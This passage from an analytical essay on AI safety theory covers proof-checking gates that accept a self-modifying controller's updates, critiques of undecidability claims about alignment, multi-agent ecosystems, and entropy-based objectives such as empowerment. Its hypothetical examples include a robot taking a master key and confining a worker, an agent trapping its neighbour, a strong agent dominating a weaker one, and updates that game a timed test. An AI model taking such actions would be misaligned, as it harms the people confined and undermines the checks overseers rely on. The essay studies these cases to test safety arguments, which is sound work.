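*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a more basic objection. An agent that proves things about its environment must start with assumed probabilities for possible environments, so its conclusions about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates, whatever logic it uses. The objection holds for claims such as "this treatment will help", but is weaker against claims about code. The book accepts that an agent can prove propositions of pure mathematics without observations, and "this program never orders more than M milligrams" is a claim of that kind.

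### Accepting only changes that preserve an invariant

An AI can change itself indefinitely while keeping a proved property. Suppose the drug pump's controller can propose any new version of itself, but a fixed program, the gate, installs a version only if it comes with a proof that it satisfies an invariant. The invariant is that the controller never exceeds the dose limit and cannot alter or bypass the gate.

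The engineers proved that the first version satisfies the invariant. The gate lets a new version replace the old one only after checking a proof that the new version satisfies it too, so every version the pump runs satisfies the invariant. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the gate checks each proof itself instead of relying on a later version's reasoning. The hospital assumes that the gate's proof system is sound.

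The guarantee also assumes that the hardware protects the gate, that E stays accurate, and that the pump waits for the gate's decision. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system which starts running its new version before the check is complete acts for a time without a certificate.

A gate that accepts an update only if it is an improvement will reject some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies such gates. In its simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0. A proposed replacement runs the gate on its own text, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept a program that is no better or reject one that is better.

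A gate that uses random numbers and may be wrong up to a third of the time is still impossible, because an ordinary program could simulate it for all possible random numbers and take the majority answer. A program that only has to pick out one improvement, if there is one, from another program's proposals is also impossible. These theorems cover only algorithms, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person, though the person can still be wrong.

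A gate that requires a proof of improvement can still be sound. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. But proving that an update is better may require proving that the old program would have run forever, and no sound proof system can prove every truth of that kind. Moser and colleagues conclude that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem leaves open how valuable these improvements are, and they may not differ much, since anyone can turn one missed program into infinitely many by adding lines that do nothing.

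Developers usually test updates instead of proving things about them. If the gate runs each program for a fixed number of steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, it can reliably find a proposal that scores higher on the timed test if there is one among them. The troublesome program, which runs the gate inside itself, no longer works because the gate takes longer than the time limit, so the program can't finish in time.

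But a series of updates can make the system worse even if each one passes the timed test. Moser and colleagues prove this with an example like the following, in which a system faces six tasks.

| Version | Correct in time (timed score) | Correct but late | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

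Each update raises the timed score by one and lowers the true score by one. The test stops before the late answers arrive, so it can't detect their loss. Nobody designed the updates to get around the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

The dose limit can't drift like this, because the gate checks every version against the same limit instead of against the previous version. The hospital can use ordinary tests to judge whether an update is an improvement, and require a proof only for the dose limit. If the tests are wrong, patients may get worse treatment, but the pump still won't exceed the limit.

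If the system is a large neural network, a gate that demanded a proof about the whole network would reject almost every update, because each round of training changes the weights and such proofs are not yet practical. It is easier to keep the dose check in a separate program that the AI can't rewrite, so that the limit holds however the network changes. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also mentions restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Like the wrapper that blocks a forbidden signal, a separate check works only for properties that can be enforced from outside the network.

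### Is it decidable whether safety will survive?

Part II of Gumbau Mezquita's paper argues that no algorithm can tell whether a system will still be safe after its next modification, even if the system is known to be safe now. It represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns any program into its next version. The rule must depend only on what the program does, so two programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour.

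The theorem concerns programs for which the change Φ doesn't affect whether they have a property P. These programs either have P both before and after the change or lack it both times. Gumbau Mezquita correctly proves by Rice's theorem that, under some conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide which programs belong to this group.

The paper then infers that the question remains undecidable for a program already known to have P. This doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, P means that the program gives an answer on every input, and Φ changes every program so that it can answer only on input 0. No program has P after the change, so if we know that a program has P now, we also know that it will lose it. The theorem still holds in this example, but only because it is undecidable which programs have P before the change.

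The conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose the current program only prints the description of some machine M, so it is obviously safe. The rule Φ produces a new version that gets this description from the old one, simulates M, and does something forbidden if M halts. The new version is safe exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every M, even though every current program is known to be safe.

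So there are update rules under which nobody can determine in general whether safety will survive. Gumbau Mezquita makes the stronger claim that algorithms can certify lasting safety only once a system has stopped changing its behaviour. But a program that prints "version 1", then "version 2" and so on changes its behaviour at every step, and it's easy to prove that it will never print anything forbidden. The pump with the gate can also keep changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita says restrictions like the gate sacrifice generality, and by the paper's definition of a general system they do. The dispute is then about whether a system that accepts only proved updates is general enough to be useful, which the theorem doesn't address.

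The paper also argues that an AI supervisor able to check everything a general AI might do must itself be a general AI, so it too needs a supervisor, and the series never ends. This assumes that every supervisor can run any computation and also modifies itself. But a supervisor can be a small, fixed program that checks proofs. The supervised AI has the harder task of finding the proof, and the supervisor only has to confirm that each step follows, as a reader could with the lift's invariant. Such a supervisor is incomplete, since it will reject safe behaviour for which it receives no proof, but because its program is fixed, it doesn't need another supervisor to monitor changes to it.

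### An ecosystem of differing agents

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, April 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Witkowski and Zenil argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that people should make use of misalignment instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose that even if nobody can guarantee that one AI will stay aligned, perhaps several could keep each other in check.

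*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, contains the proof of impossibility. It describes an agent that simulates a machine M. The agent's outputs settle down if M halts and keep varying if M doesn't. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether its outputs will settle down. The supplement extends this result to "any LLM AI agent" and adds that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason.

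Neither extension follows from the proof. Like the earlier undecidability proofs, it implies nothing about any particular language model. An agent can settle on harmful answers or keep varying among harmless ones, so settling down isn't the same as being aligned. A wrapper can steer any program by blocking a forbidden signal.

The proposed remedy, which the paper calls "agentic neurodivergence", is an ecosystem of agents that pursue different goals. One might maximise overall welfare, another might follow fixed rules, and others might seek truth or novelty. No central controller directs the agents, because the controller would be one more agent that nobody could control. If one system starts to behave harmfully, the others can counterbalance it, according to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026).

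The supplement gives a short mathematical argument for diversity. If the agents are independent and their goals unrelated, the probability that all of them behave harmfully falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of ten agents has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65%. Adding agents therefore helps only if the other agents can stop a harmful one, which the calculation doesn't cover. The argument also fails if the agents share a flaw. If there is a 1% chance that a mistake in common training data makes all of them harmful, adding agents can't bring the chance that all are harmful below 1%.

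Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had AI models debate ten ethical questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of the Earth's resources even at the cost of radical change to civilisation. They ran the debates once with commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, and once with open models, and analysed 1,029 comments. Each debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or when the models began to repeat themselves. A human expert tried to provoke the commercial models into changing their positions, a role that two of the models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, took in the open group. The researchers combined the meaning, emotional tone and complexity of successive comments into a stability index, and counted a sharp fall in the index as a change of opinion.

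The commercial models rarely changed their opinions and kept to a few themes. The open models changed theirs often, mostly under the influence of the two provocateurs, and their comments fell into more than 12 clusters by meaning. The paper concludes that open models make a more resilient ecosystem.

The results don't support that conclusion well. The two groups differed in their provocateurs as well as their models, so the human expert may have been less persuasive than the two AI agents. The index measures what agents write, which may differ from what they would do. Above all, the experiment didn't test whether a varied group of agents can stop a harmful one. If anything, the open debates suggest the opposite, since the provocateurs led other models to accept or tolerate their subversive arguments.

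An earlier version raises doubts about independence. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, report that the commercial models grew more alike in tone as the debates went on and that agreements outnumbered disagreements by 87. They suggest that shared biases in the training data might explain the similarities. The later experiment's main finding, that agents influence one another, makes independence even harder to assume.

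A group of communicating programs is equivalent to one larger program, so the paper's undecidability argument applies to such an ecosystem just as it does to a single AI. The argument rules out only a general method for proving safety, and people can still prove things about particular ecosystems. If the argument were enough to make a single AI impossible to align, it would defeat the proposal too.

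Suppose a hospital gives a treatment only if at least two of three AI agents approve it. If no two agents approve the same harmful treatment, the hospital never gives a harmful one. The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on the agents' values. But it needs a fixed voting rule that the agents can't change, which brings back some of the central control that the paper's approach is meant to avoid. It also assumes that no two agents make the same mistake, which is doubtful if one can persuade another.

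Without a fixed rule, the proof would have to cover how the agents respond to each other, and opposition doesn't guarantee stability. Suppose two agents each return halfway to a moderate position when left alone, but also move away from whatever the other one does:

x′ = 0.5x − 0.7y

y′ = 0.7 × (−x) + 0.5y

If the agents start at 1 and −1, they move to 1.2 and −1.2 after one step and to about 6.19 and −6.19 after ten. They are as unstable as the two shops that copied each other, except that these agents move apart. With 0.4 in place of 0.7, they would settle down. To prove that such an ecosystem is stable, somebody would need a limit on how strongly its members react to each other, and a reason to think the limit will still hold after they learn from those interactions.

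## Objectives built on entropy and future options

Designers who list what people value usually leave something out. Some researchers hope to avoid the list by giving an agent one general quantity to maximise. This quantity measures how many futures are open and is defined without reference to any particular goal.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. Most would also rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned. Salge and colleagues think these are all preferences for being prepared, and that a formula could capture preparedness.

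Specific goals can also be arbitrary. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose designer could reward the weight or volume of the dust it collects, its energy efficiency, or some mixture of these. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross went further, saying in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) that his software "does not require the explicit specification of a goal".

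### Causal path entropy

The formula behind that software comes from Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*. They define the causal path entropy of a system's present state X as

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x | X) ln Pr(x | X) Dx.

Here x is a path, meaning one complete way the system could move during the next τ seconds, and the integral adds up the contributions of all possible paths. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, only sets the units. The entropy is high when many different paths are about equally likely. The causal entropic force then pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

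F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ).

In a simple version, a particle moves along a corridor of five squares. At each step it goes left or right with equal probability, except that from an end square it can only move inwards. There are four equally likely two-step paths from the middle square, which gives 2 bits of entropy, and two from an end square, which gives 1 bit. The entropies of the five squares are, in order, 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 bits, so the force points towards the middle.

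The force has two free parameters, T_c and τ. Doubling T_c doubles the force. Wissner-Gross and Freer call T_c a temperature, but it isn't the temperature of any object. τ is how far ahead the calculation extends. With a horizon of one step, the squares score 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so moving from the second square to the middle gains nothing. The force vanishes if τ shrinks to zero, if the system behaves the same way everywhere, or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic and each state therefore has only one possible path.

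### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations. For a world in state r,

𝔈(r) = max I(S; A | r),

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions and S is what its sensors register afterwards. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions at random. Engineers call this kind of maximum a channel capacity, and they use it for the most information that a noisy telephone line can carry. In empowerment, the agent's actions are at one end of the line and its own sensors are at the other. The quantity depends on what the agent could do, even if it never does it.

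In a noise-free world, empowerment reduces to counting. The mutual information is

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Without noise, each action leads to exactly one observation, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. H(S) reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n reachable observations are equally likely.

Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. In the open it can reach 5 squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach 3, which gives about 1.6 bits. Over two steps in the open, its 25 possible action sequences lead to only 13 different squares, so its empowerment is about 3.7 bits. These figures assume that the robot can tell the squares apart. If its only sensor registers whether it is touching a wall, its empowerment is at most 1 bit.

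Future state maximisation is a simpler rule. The agent counts the distinct states it could reach after a fixed number of steps, and moves to where that count is highest. In a noise-free world where the agent can tell all the states apart, this ranks positions exactly as empowerment does, because empowerment is then the log₂ of the count, which rises whenever the count does.

### The maximum occupancy principle

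An agent with high empowerment may still do the same thing every day. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose an objective that requires the agent to use its options. Their maximum occupancy principle values a starting state s at

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are at time t, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is after each action. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes the distant future count for less.

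An agent that follows this principle avoids death without being told to. A dead agent has only one action and one outcome forever, so its future entropy is zero. If α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.9, a free choice among five moves at every step has a value of ln 5 / (1 − 0.9), or about 16.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested such an agent in a simulation of four rooms, each with food in a corner. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step and died if it ran out. It explored all four rooms, but when its energy was low, it headed for food with little or no variation in its actions. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, while one that moved at random died before exploring much.

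They also prove that path entropy is the only measure of occupancy that varies smoothly, gives more credit for less likely paths, and adds up over the parts of a path. The theorem is about how to measure occupancy, so it gives no reason to think that an agent that maximises occupancy will do what people want.

### Heat, randomness and options

None of these quantities is the same as thermodynamic entropy production. A robot that burns down its charging station produces a lot of thermodynamic entropy, because the fire turns fuel into heat and smoke, but it leaves itself with fewer possible futures. Nor does the second law of thermodynamics make objects move toward states with more future options. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) explains that Wissner-Gross and Freer simply imposed their force on the particles. Some physicists have proposed that systems change in whatever way produces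 entropy fastest, but according to Salge and colleagues, attempts to derive this from basic physics have failed.

Path entropy also differs from the randomness bonus common in reinforcement learning, where designers add a term such as αH(A | s) to an ordinary reward so that the agent keeps trying different actions. The reward still defines the task in that setup, whereas the maximum occupancy principle removes the reward and keeps only the entropy.

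A small change to the entropy term can remove an agent's preference for having options. An agent that chooses evenly among ten actions has an action entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3, compared with about 0.7 if it has only two. Some designers instead measure how far the agent's choices depart from an even choice among the available actions. An agent that chooses evenly then scores zero in both cases, so the term gives it no reason to prefer having ten actions.

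Random noise can increase path entropy without increasing empowerment. Suppose an agent has two possible moves and can always see which one it made, so its empowerment is 1 bit. It is then placed in front of a screen that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random each second, whatever the agent does. If the screen counts as part of the system, each second of viewing adds 10 bits of path entropy. If the screen is in only one room, an agent that maximises path entropy has a reason to go and watch it. But the screen raises both H(S) and H(S | A) by 10 bits, to 11 and 10, so empowerment is still 1 bit.

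Under the maximum occupancy principle, the effect of such noise depends on β. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy, so that the agent jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever action it chose. A larger β made the room more attractive. With β at 0.3, whether the agent sought out or avoided the room depended on γ, because it also needed to reach food reliably in the future.

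### The 2013 experiments

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied their force to four simulated mechanical systems. A particle in a box moved towards the centre. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole upright and kept it there. In a third simulation, a large disc could not enter a tube that held a small disc, but it freed the small disc by knocking another one into the tube.

The fourth simulation matters most for claims about cooperation. It was based on experiments in which pairs of chimpanzees, rooks or elephants must pull both ends of a rope at the same time to get an object. Two discs, I and II, stood for the animals. Each was in its own compartment with a lightweight "handle" disc. A string connected the two handles and ran around a horizontal bar that could move up and down. A target, Disc III, sat on the bar, where neither Disc I nor Disc II could reach it at first.

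Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the causal entropic force to Discs I and II independently. The two discs lined up and pushed down on both handles together, which lowered the bar and let both discs hit Disc III and move it around. The suggested explanation is that a movable Disc III allows a greater variety of future paths than one out of reach.

The set-up favoured this result. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag forces so that pulling both ends together moved the target much more strongly than pulling one end or pulling at different times. They also started the two discs in uneven positions, so that bad timing would pull the string away from one of them. This made coordination harder, but also the only good way to reach the target. In all four systems, interesting behaviour appeared when the force was strong compared with the system's energies and the horizon τ was long compared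 with the time its movements took. For the pole, the force had to be strong enough to lift it, and τ had to be longer than the pole would take to swing through a semicircle.

The discs also had no conflicting objectives. Wissner-Gross and Freer measure path diversity over every moving part of the system, including the parts that the force doesn't act on. The entropy that guided Disc I therefore included the possible movements of Disc II and the target. A robot that counted only its own future movements would have a different objective.

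### Does the formula explain the behaviour?

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force should be zero for most of these systems. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. If the random noise is equally strong everywhere, every step adds the same amount wherever the system is. All starting states then have the same path entropy, so it doesn't rise in any direction. According to Kappen, the 2013 examples all have noise of this kind.

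The corridor produced a force only because its end squares allowed one move instead of two. If a particle that tries to leave the corridor instead bounces back into the same square, every square has two equally likely outcomes at each step, the two-step entropy is 2 bits everywhere, and the force disappears. Kappen argues that the elastic walls in the 2013 simulations likewise leave path entropy unchanged. Walls that absorbed the particle could produce a force, but then the behaviour would come entirely from the walls. The derivation by Wissner-Gross and Freer gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, so the results may depend on how their software handled the edges.

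Kappen allows a possible exception. If the calculation leaves out some of the moving parts, the argument no longer applies, and this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles. But the 2013 paper doesn't mention this condition, and a proof that the discs must cooperate would need it as a premise.

There appears to be no published independent rerun of the cooperation puzzle. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) describes a simulated ball that also stays away from the walls of its box, but it uses a different objective, and hitting a wall halves the ball's speed. The paper cites the 2013 result without repeating the experiment. So the cooperation puzzle is still a report of what one group's software did, and it isn't clear that the behaviour follows from the published formula.

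The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a different criticism in the New Yorker in May 2013. One of their complaints was that the physics was made up, since real particles don't behave this way, as Ball (2013) reports in *Stuck in the middle again*. Davis's *Writings for a general audience* lists the article as *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*. Wissner-Gross had described his work to Inside Science as "a grand unified theory of intelligence".

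Ball replied that physicists often ask what would happen under an imaginary law, and that this helps them find out which features of a system matter. He thought the paper was modest, but he understood the critics' scepticism after watching a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. The video claimed that the software could make money trading stocks without being told to, and Ball asked whether it had made money or only done well in a simple simulation.

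Whether real particles obey the force matters little for designing an AI, because engineers can program an agent to follow any rule they like. Ball quotes another, more relevant point from Davis, who wrote that physicists may admire a short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, whereas AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care very little about brevity. Brevity isn't enough for safety either, because a short objective is useful only if people can work out what an agent that maximises it will do to them.

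### "Deep alignment"

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, uses entropy to explain what it takes for a machine to value anything. Kiefer argues that entropy maximisation under constraints drives living things. Maximising entropy gives them a tendency to move and change, and constraints such as body structure and past learning shape that tendency. On this reading, empowerment, causal entropic forces and maximum occupancy are all versions of constrained entropy maximisation.

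But Kiefer doesn't think programming one of these formulas into an ordinary computer would be enough. Digital hardware suppresses small physical fluctuations so that the program runs exactly as written. Kiefer claims that such fluctuations help to form beliefs and desires in a living brain. In Kiefer's view, a machine would need hardware where fluctuations play a similar role to have values of its own, and therefore to share ours. Kiefer calls this deep alignment, and regards entropic motivation as necessary for genuine alignment.

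Kiefer acknowledges that this guarantees little, and accepts that plankton count as deeply aligned with human beings. Agreement on concrete values also depends on culture, learning and a similar scale of agency, which Kiefer says little about. Murderers are a counterexample to any stronger claim, because they are living agents with the right kind of hardware and still kill people.

The proposal would also make verification harder. Kiefer sees it as a strength of living systems that every level of their control structure can in principle change. The drug pump's guarantee, however, depended on a gate that the controller could never alter.

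### Whose futures count

An entropic objective can be precise and still be underspecified, like the reward that left a robot free to break the vase. For example, a hospital robot that maximises its own empowerment might be able to reach as many places from a parking bay where it blocks a patient's door as from one where it doesn't, so its objective would give it no reason to avoid blocking the door.

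Counting the patient's futures would break this tie, but the designer then has to decide how to count them. Suppose the robot can take the only master key to a building. If it leaves the key, the robot and a woman who works there can each reach 4 rooms. If it takes the key, it can reach 32 rooms and she can't leave the one she is in. With no noise, the empowerment of each is the logarithm of the number of rooms they can reach.

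| What the robot maximises | Leave the key | Take the key | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own empowerment | 2 bits | 5 bits | take |
| The woman's empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | leave |
| The sum of the two | 4 bits | 5 bits | take |
| The lower of the two | 2 bits | 0 bits | leave |

All four objectives are exact, and a verifier could check which choice is optimal under each. Nothing in information theory favours one over another. Choosing between them requires deciding how much the robot's freedom matters compared with the woman's, which is the kind of value judgement that the single quantity was supposed to replace.

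Wissner-Gross has acknowledged that the choice matters. In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, he predicts that machines which seek freedom will be kind, because understanding people helps them collaborate and because destructive acts are usually hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom. Yet he also advises designers, for safety, to consider making machines maximise humanity's future freedom of action instead of their own. The advice is sensible, since an irreversible act can reduce one party's freedom while increasing another's, as the key does. But people's options conflict, so a designer would still have to choose between something like the third and fourth rows of the table.

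Even for one person, the number of options is a poor guide to what she values. A choice among 1,024 ringtones counts as 10 bits, while the choice of whether to have an operation counts as 1 bit. A man who is trying to stop drinking may ask a household robot to reduce his options by keeping whisky out of the house. A designer could give some outcomes more weight or exclude some, but would then be writing a list of values again.

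## Whether cooperation follows from such an objective

The robot that takes the master key gains options and leaves the woman with none. Someone who expects such robots to turn out friendly could reply that this one is short-sighted, because the woman might have opened other doors for it later, and people who are locked in tend to look for a way to switch the robot off. On this view, an agent that values having options and looks far enough ahead will help others without being told to.

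*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a bold version of the idea, calling cooperation "the stable attractor in complex adaptive systems". An attractor is a state that a system approaches from every nearby starting point, as the two shops' prices return to their usual level when the coupling between them is weak. The author's evidence is that cells cooperate to form tissues and organs, and that cancer begins when a cell stops cooperating. The author concludes that defection is a malfunction, beneficial only to agents that can't foresee all its consequences, and that a superintelligent AI would foresee them.

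The author accepts that a hostile superintelligence is logically possible, and predicts only that AI descended from today's language models won't be one, partly because those models learn from human writing. That reason is unrelated to entropic objectives, and human writing also contains plenty of advice on betrayal. The claim about attractors is more general, and someone might try to prove it.

### The premises

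A cooperative outcome is one in which every party does at least as well as it would have done without the interaction, and at least one does better. To apply the definition, someone must decide how to measure "well" and what would have happened without the interaction. With options as the measure, the argument runs like this:

1. The agent prefers states from which it can reach more futures.
2. In the long run it can reach more futures if other agents are alive and free, because they discover and make things that it could not.
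3. Harming or confining them would cost it more futures than it gained.
4. The agent is capable enough to know this.
5. So it will preserve and help them, and the cooperation will last.

The first premise states the objective and the fourth states how capable the agent is. The second and third are claims about the world, and the objective does not make them true.

The second premise is also easy to overestimate, because an agent can benefit from others being alive without benefiting from their being free, as a farmer benefits from cows. The essay argues that intelligent life may be extremely rare, so destroying it would be like burning the only library. That is a reason to preserve intelligent life, but an agent could do so while keeping it confined.

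The biological evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes. A liver cell that works for the body helps copies of its own genes survive, and an AI has no such tie to people. Parasites and their hosts have also lived together for millions of years, which shows that an arrangement can be stable and still be bad for some of those in it.

### A door that opens or stays shut

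Agents A and B are in adjacent rooms of four cells each. Only A can open the door between them. A prefers whichever state lets it reach more cells, and it correctly predicts everything B will do. With the door shut, each agent can reach four cells, which is 2 bits.

If B would keep out of A's way, opening the door lets each of them reach all 8 cells, so A opens it. If B would come in and crowd A into 2 cells, keeping the other 6, A leaves the door shut. In a third building, the door swings into B's room, so A opens it because that traps B in one corner cell and lets A reach the other 7.

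| What happens if A opens the door | A's options, shut → open | B's options, shut → open | A's choice | Cooperative outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps out of the way | 2 → 3 bits | 2 → 3 bits | open | yes |
| B crowds A | 2 → 1 bit | 2 → 2.6 bits | keep shut | no |
| The door traps B | 2 → 2.8 bits | 2 → 0 bits | open | no |

The objective is the same in every row, so the crowded room and the trapped neighbour are countermodels to the claim that a capable agent with this objective must cooperate. Better foresight doesn't ensure cooperation either. A keeps the door shut because it correctly predicts B's response. If it had counted the cells without considering that response, it would have opened the door to the neighbour who wanted to crowd it.

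A proof that A will open the door needs a premise about B, such as that B will always leave A more than 4 cells. A proof that the outcome is cooperative also needs the premise that opening the door won't reduce B's options. Both premises belong in the environment model, E. Someone would have to justify them for every door the agent might meet, including after A and B have learned from each other.

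### The long run

A defender could object that the example involves only one door, and that B might repay A's help tomorrow. Game theorists study repayment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

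Suppose both players follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is stable if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. With δ at 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14, so neither player has a reason to defect.

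But permanent defection is also stable, whatever δ is. If both players always defect, each gets 10 points when δ is 0.9. A player who cooperates once, in the first round, gets 0 in that round instead of 1 and gains nothing later, for a total of 9. Two patient players who want the highest long-run payoff, and who predict each other perfectly, may therefore cooperate for ever or defect for ever, so cooperation does not follow from that objective alone.

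This is a counterexample to the claim in *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* that cooperation is the only rational choice for an agent that sees all the consequences. Each defector sees exactly what would happen if it cooperated alone. Both would prefer to switch together, since mutual cooperation is worth three times as much, but neither can make that happen alone.

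Some stable arrangements are cooperative by definition but still unattractive. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds the first defects and the second cooperates. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. With δ at 0.9, the arrangement is stable and worth about 39.5 points to the first player and 15.8 to the second. The second player does better than the 10 points from permanent defection, so the outcome is cooperative if permanent defection was the alternative. The second player would have received 30 points if both had cooperated in every round.

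The threat of punishment also works only if the victim can still punish after a defection. Suppose the first player is strong enough that a single defection gives it permanent control, worth 5 points in every round. Defecting is then worth 5/(1 − δ), more than the 3/(1 − δ) from continued cooperation, however patient the player is. An argument for cooperation with a very capable AI therefore can't depend on people always being able to retaliate.

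### Pendulums of unequal strength

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in simulated agents that maximise their own empowerment. In the simulation, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums. Each agent can twist only its own pendulum's hinge and sense only that pendulum's angle.

Each agent treats the other's possible actions as noise that interferes with its control of its own future. The software adjusts the agents' ranges of possible actions in turn until neither could increase its own empowerment by changing alone. Each agent then takes the action that leads to the state where its own empowerment is highest, assuming the other does nothing in the meantime.

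When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end upright together. Shah and colleagues call this cooperation, but it may not meet the definition of a cooperative outcome because they don't compare it with two pendulums that have no tendon. An agent whose maximum torque was below about 0.5 in the simulation's units never got upright.

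Both agents had high empowerment when upright together, but generally less than a strong agent had when it dominated a weak one. If agents of this kind could choose how strong to become, they might have a reason to leave the cooperative region. People who expect a superintelligent AI to cooperate are describing an agent far stronger than its partners, which is the condition under which dominance appears in this model.

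### A flock that splits in two

In their second simulation, Shah and colleagues used a flock of 125 agents based on the Vicsek model, which is standard in physics. Each agent moves at constant speed and tends to turn towards the average direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also let each agent control its own turning, and had it maximise its control over its own heading.

Without that control, the flock soon flew in one direction and the agents' average empowerment fell, because the neighbours' pull increasingly determined where each one went. With it, the flock formed a band containing two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed substantially higher.

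In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019), Charlesworth and Turner had obtained the opposite pattern from a closely related objective. Their agents acted to keep as many future states as possible within reach. Shah and colleagues describe these states as distinct views of the other agents through a simple artificial retina. The agents stayed together, flew in the same direction and avoided collisions, although the objective specified none of these behaviours. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) likewise reports that agents can often maximise the entropy of their future paths by staying in a group.

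Shah and colleagues give the choice of sensors as one reason for the difference. An agent that counts views probably gains from keeping others in sight, whereas an agent that senses only its own heading loses when its neighbours pull that heading towards theirs. The Vicsek model's built-in pull may also contribute. Philippe Capdepuy, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2007 that a quantity of this kind could serve as a universal utility for collective behaviour, and in 2012 they examined how coordination affects agents that share an environment. The later flocking results suggest that such a utility, even if universal, does not always produce the same behaviour.

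The agents that split into two streams had higher average empowerment than those that flew together, so it would be a mistake to call the aligned flock cooperative and the split one hostile. The higher average doesn't make the split cooperative either, because an average can rise while some agents end up worse off.

Designers can also choose an information measure that favours coordination. In *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, Cuervo and Alzate (2020) trained agents to share a renewable resource. Each agent's objective combined its own payoff with the mutual information between its actions and those of its neighbours, and Cuervo and Alzate concluded that the information term promoted cooperation. But if one agent chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, its actions share 1 bit of mutual information with those of a second agent that always copies it,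 and also with those of one that always does the opposite. The information term rewards both kinds of coordination equally, so any preference for the useful kind has to come from the payoffs.

All of these models leave out most of what makes cooperation possible among people, such as promises, reputations and courts. They also simplify how agents reason about each other. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), each agent maximises its own path entropy but assumes that the others will keep moving as they are, which, according to a footnote, is not strictly self-consistent. So the simulations are a poor guide to how an AI would treat people. But one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and the strong pendulum holding down the weak one refutes the claim that maximising options always produces cooperation.

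### Options and control

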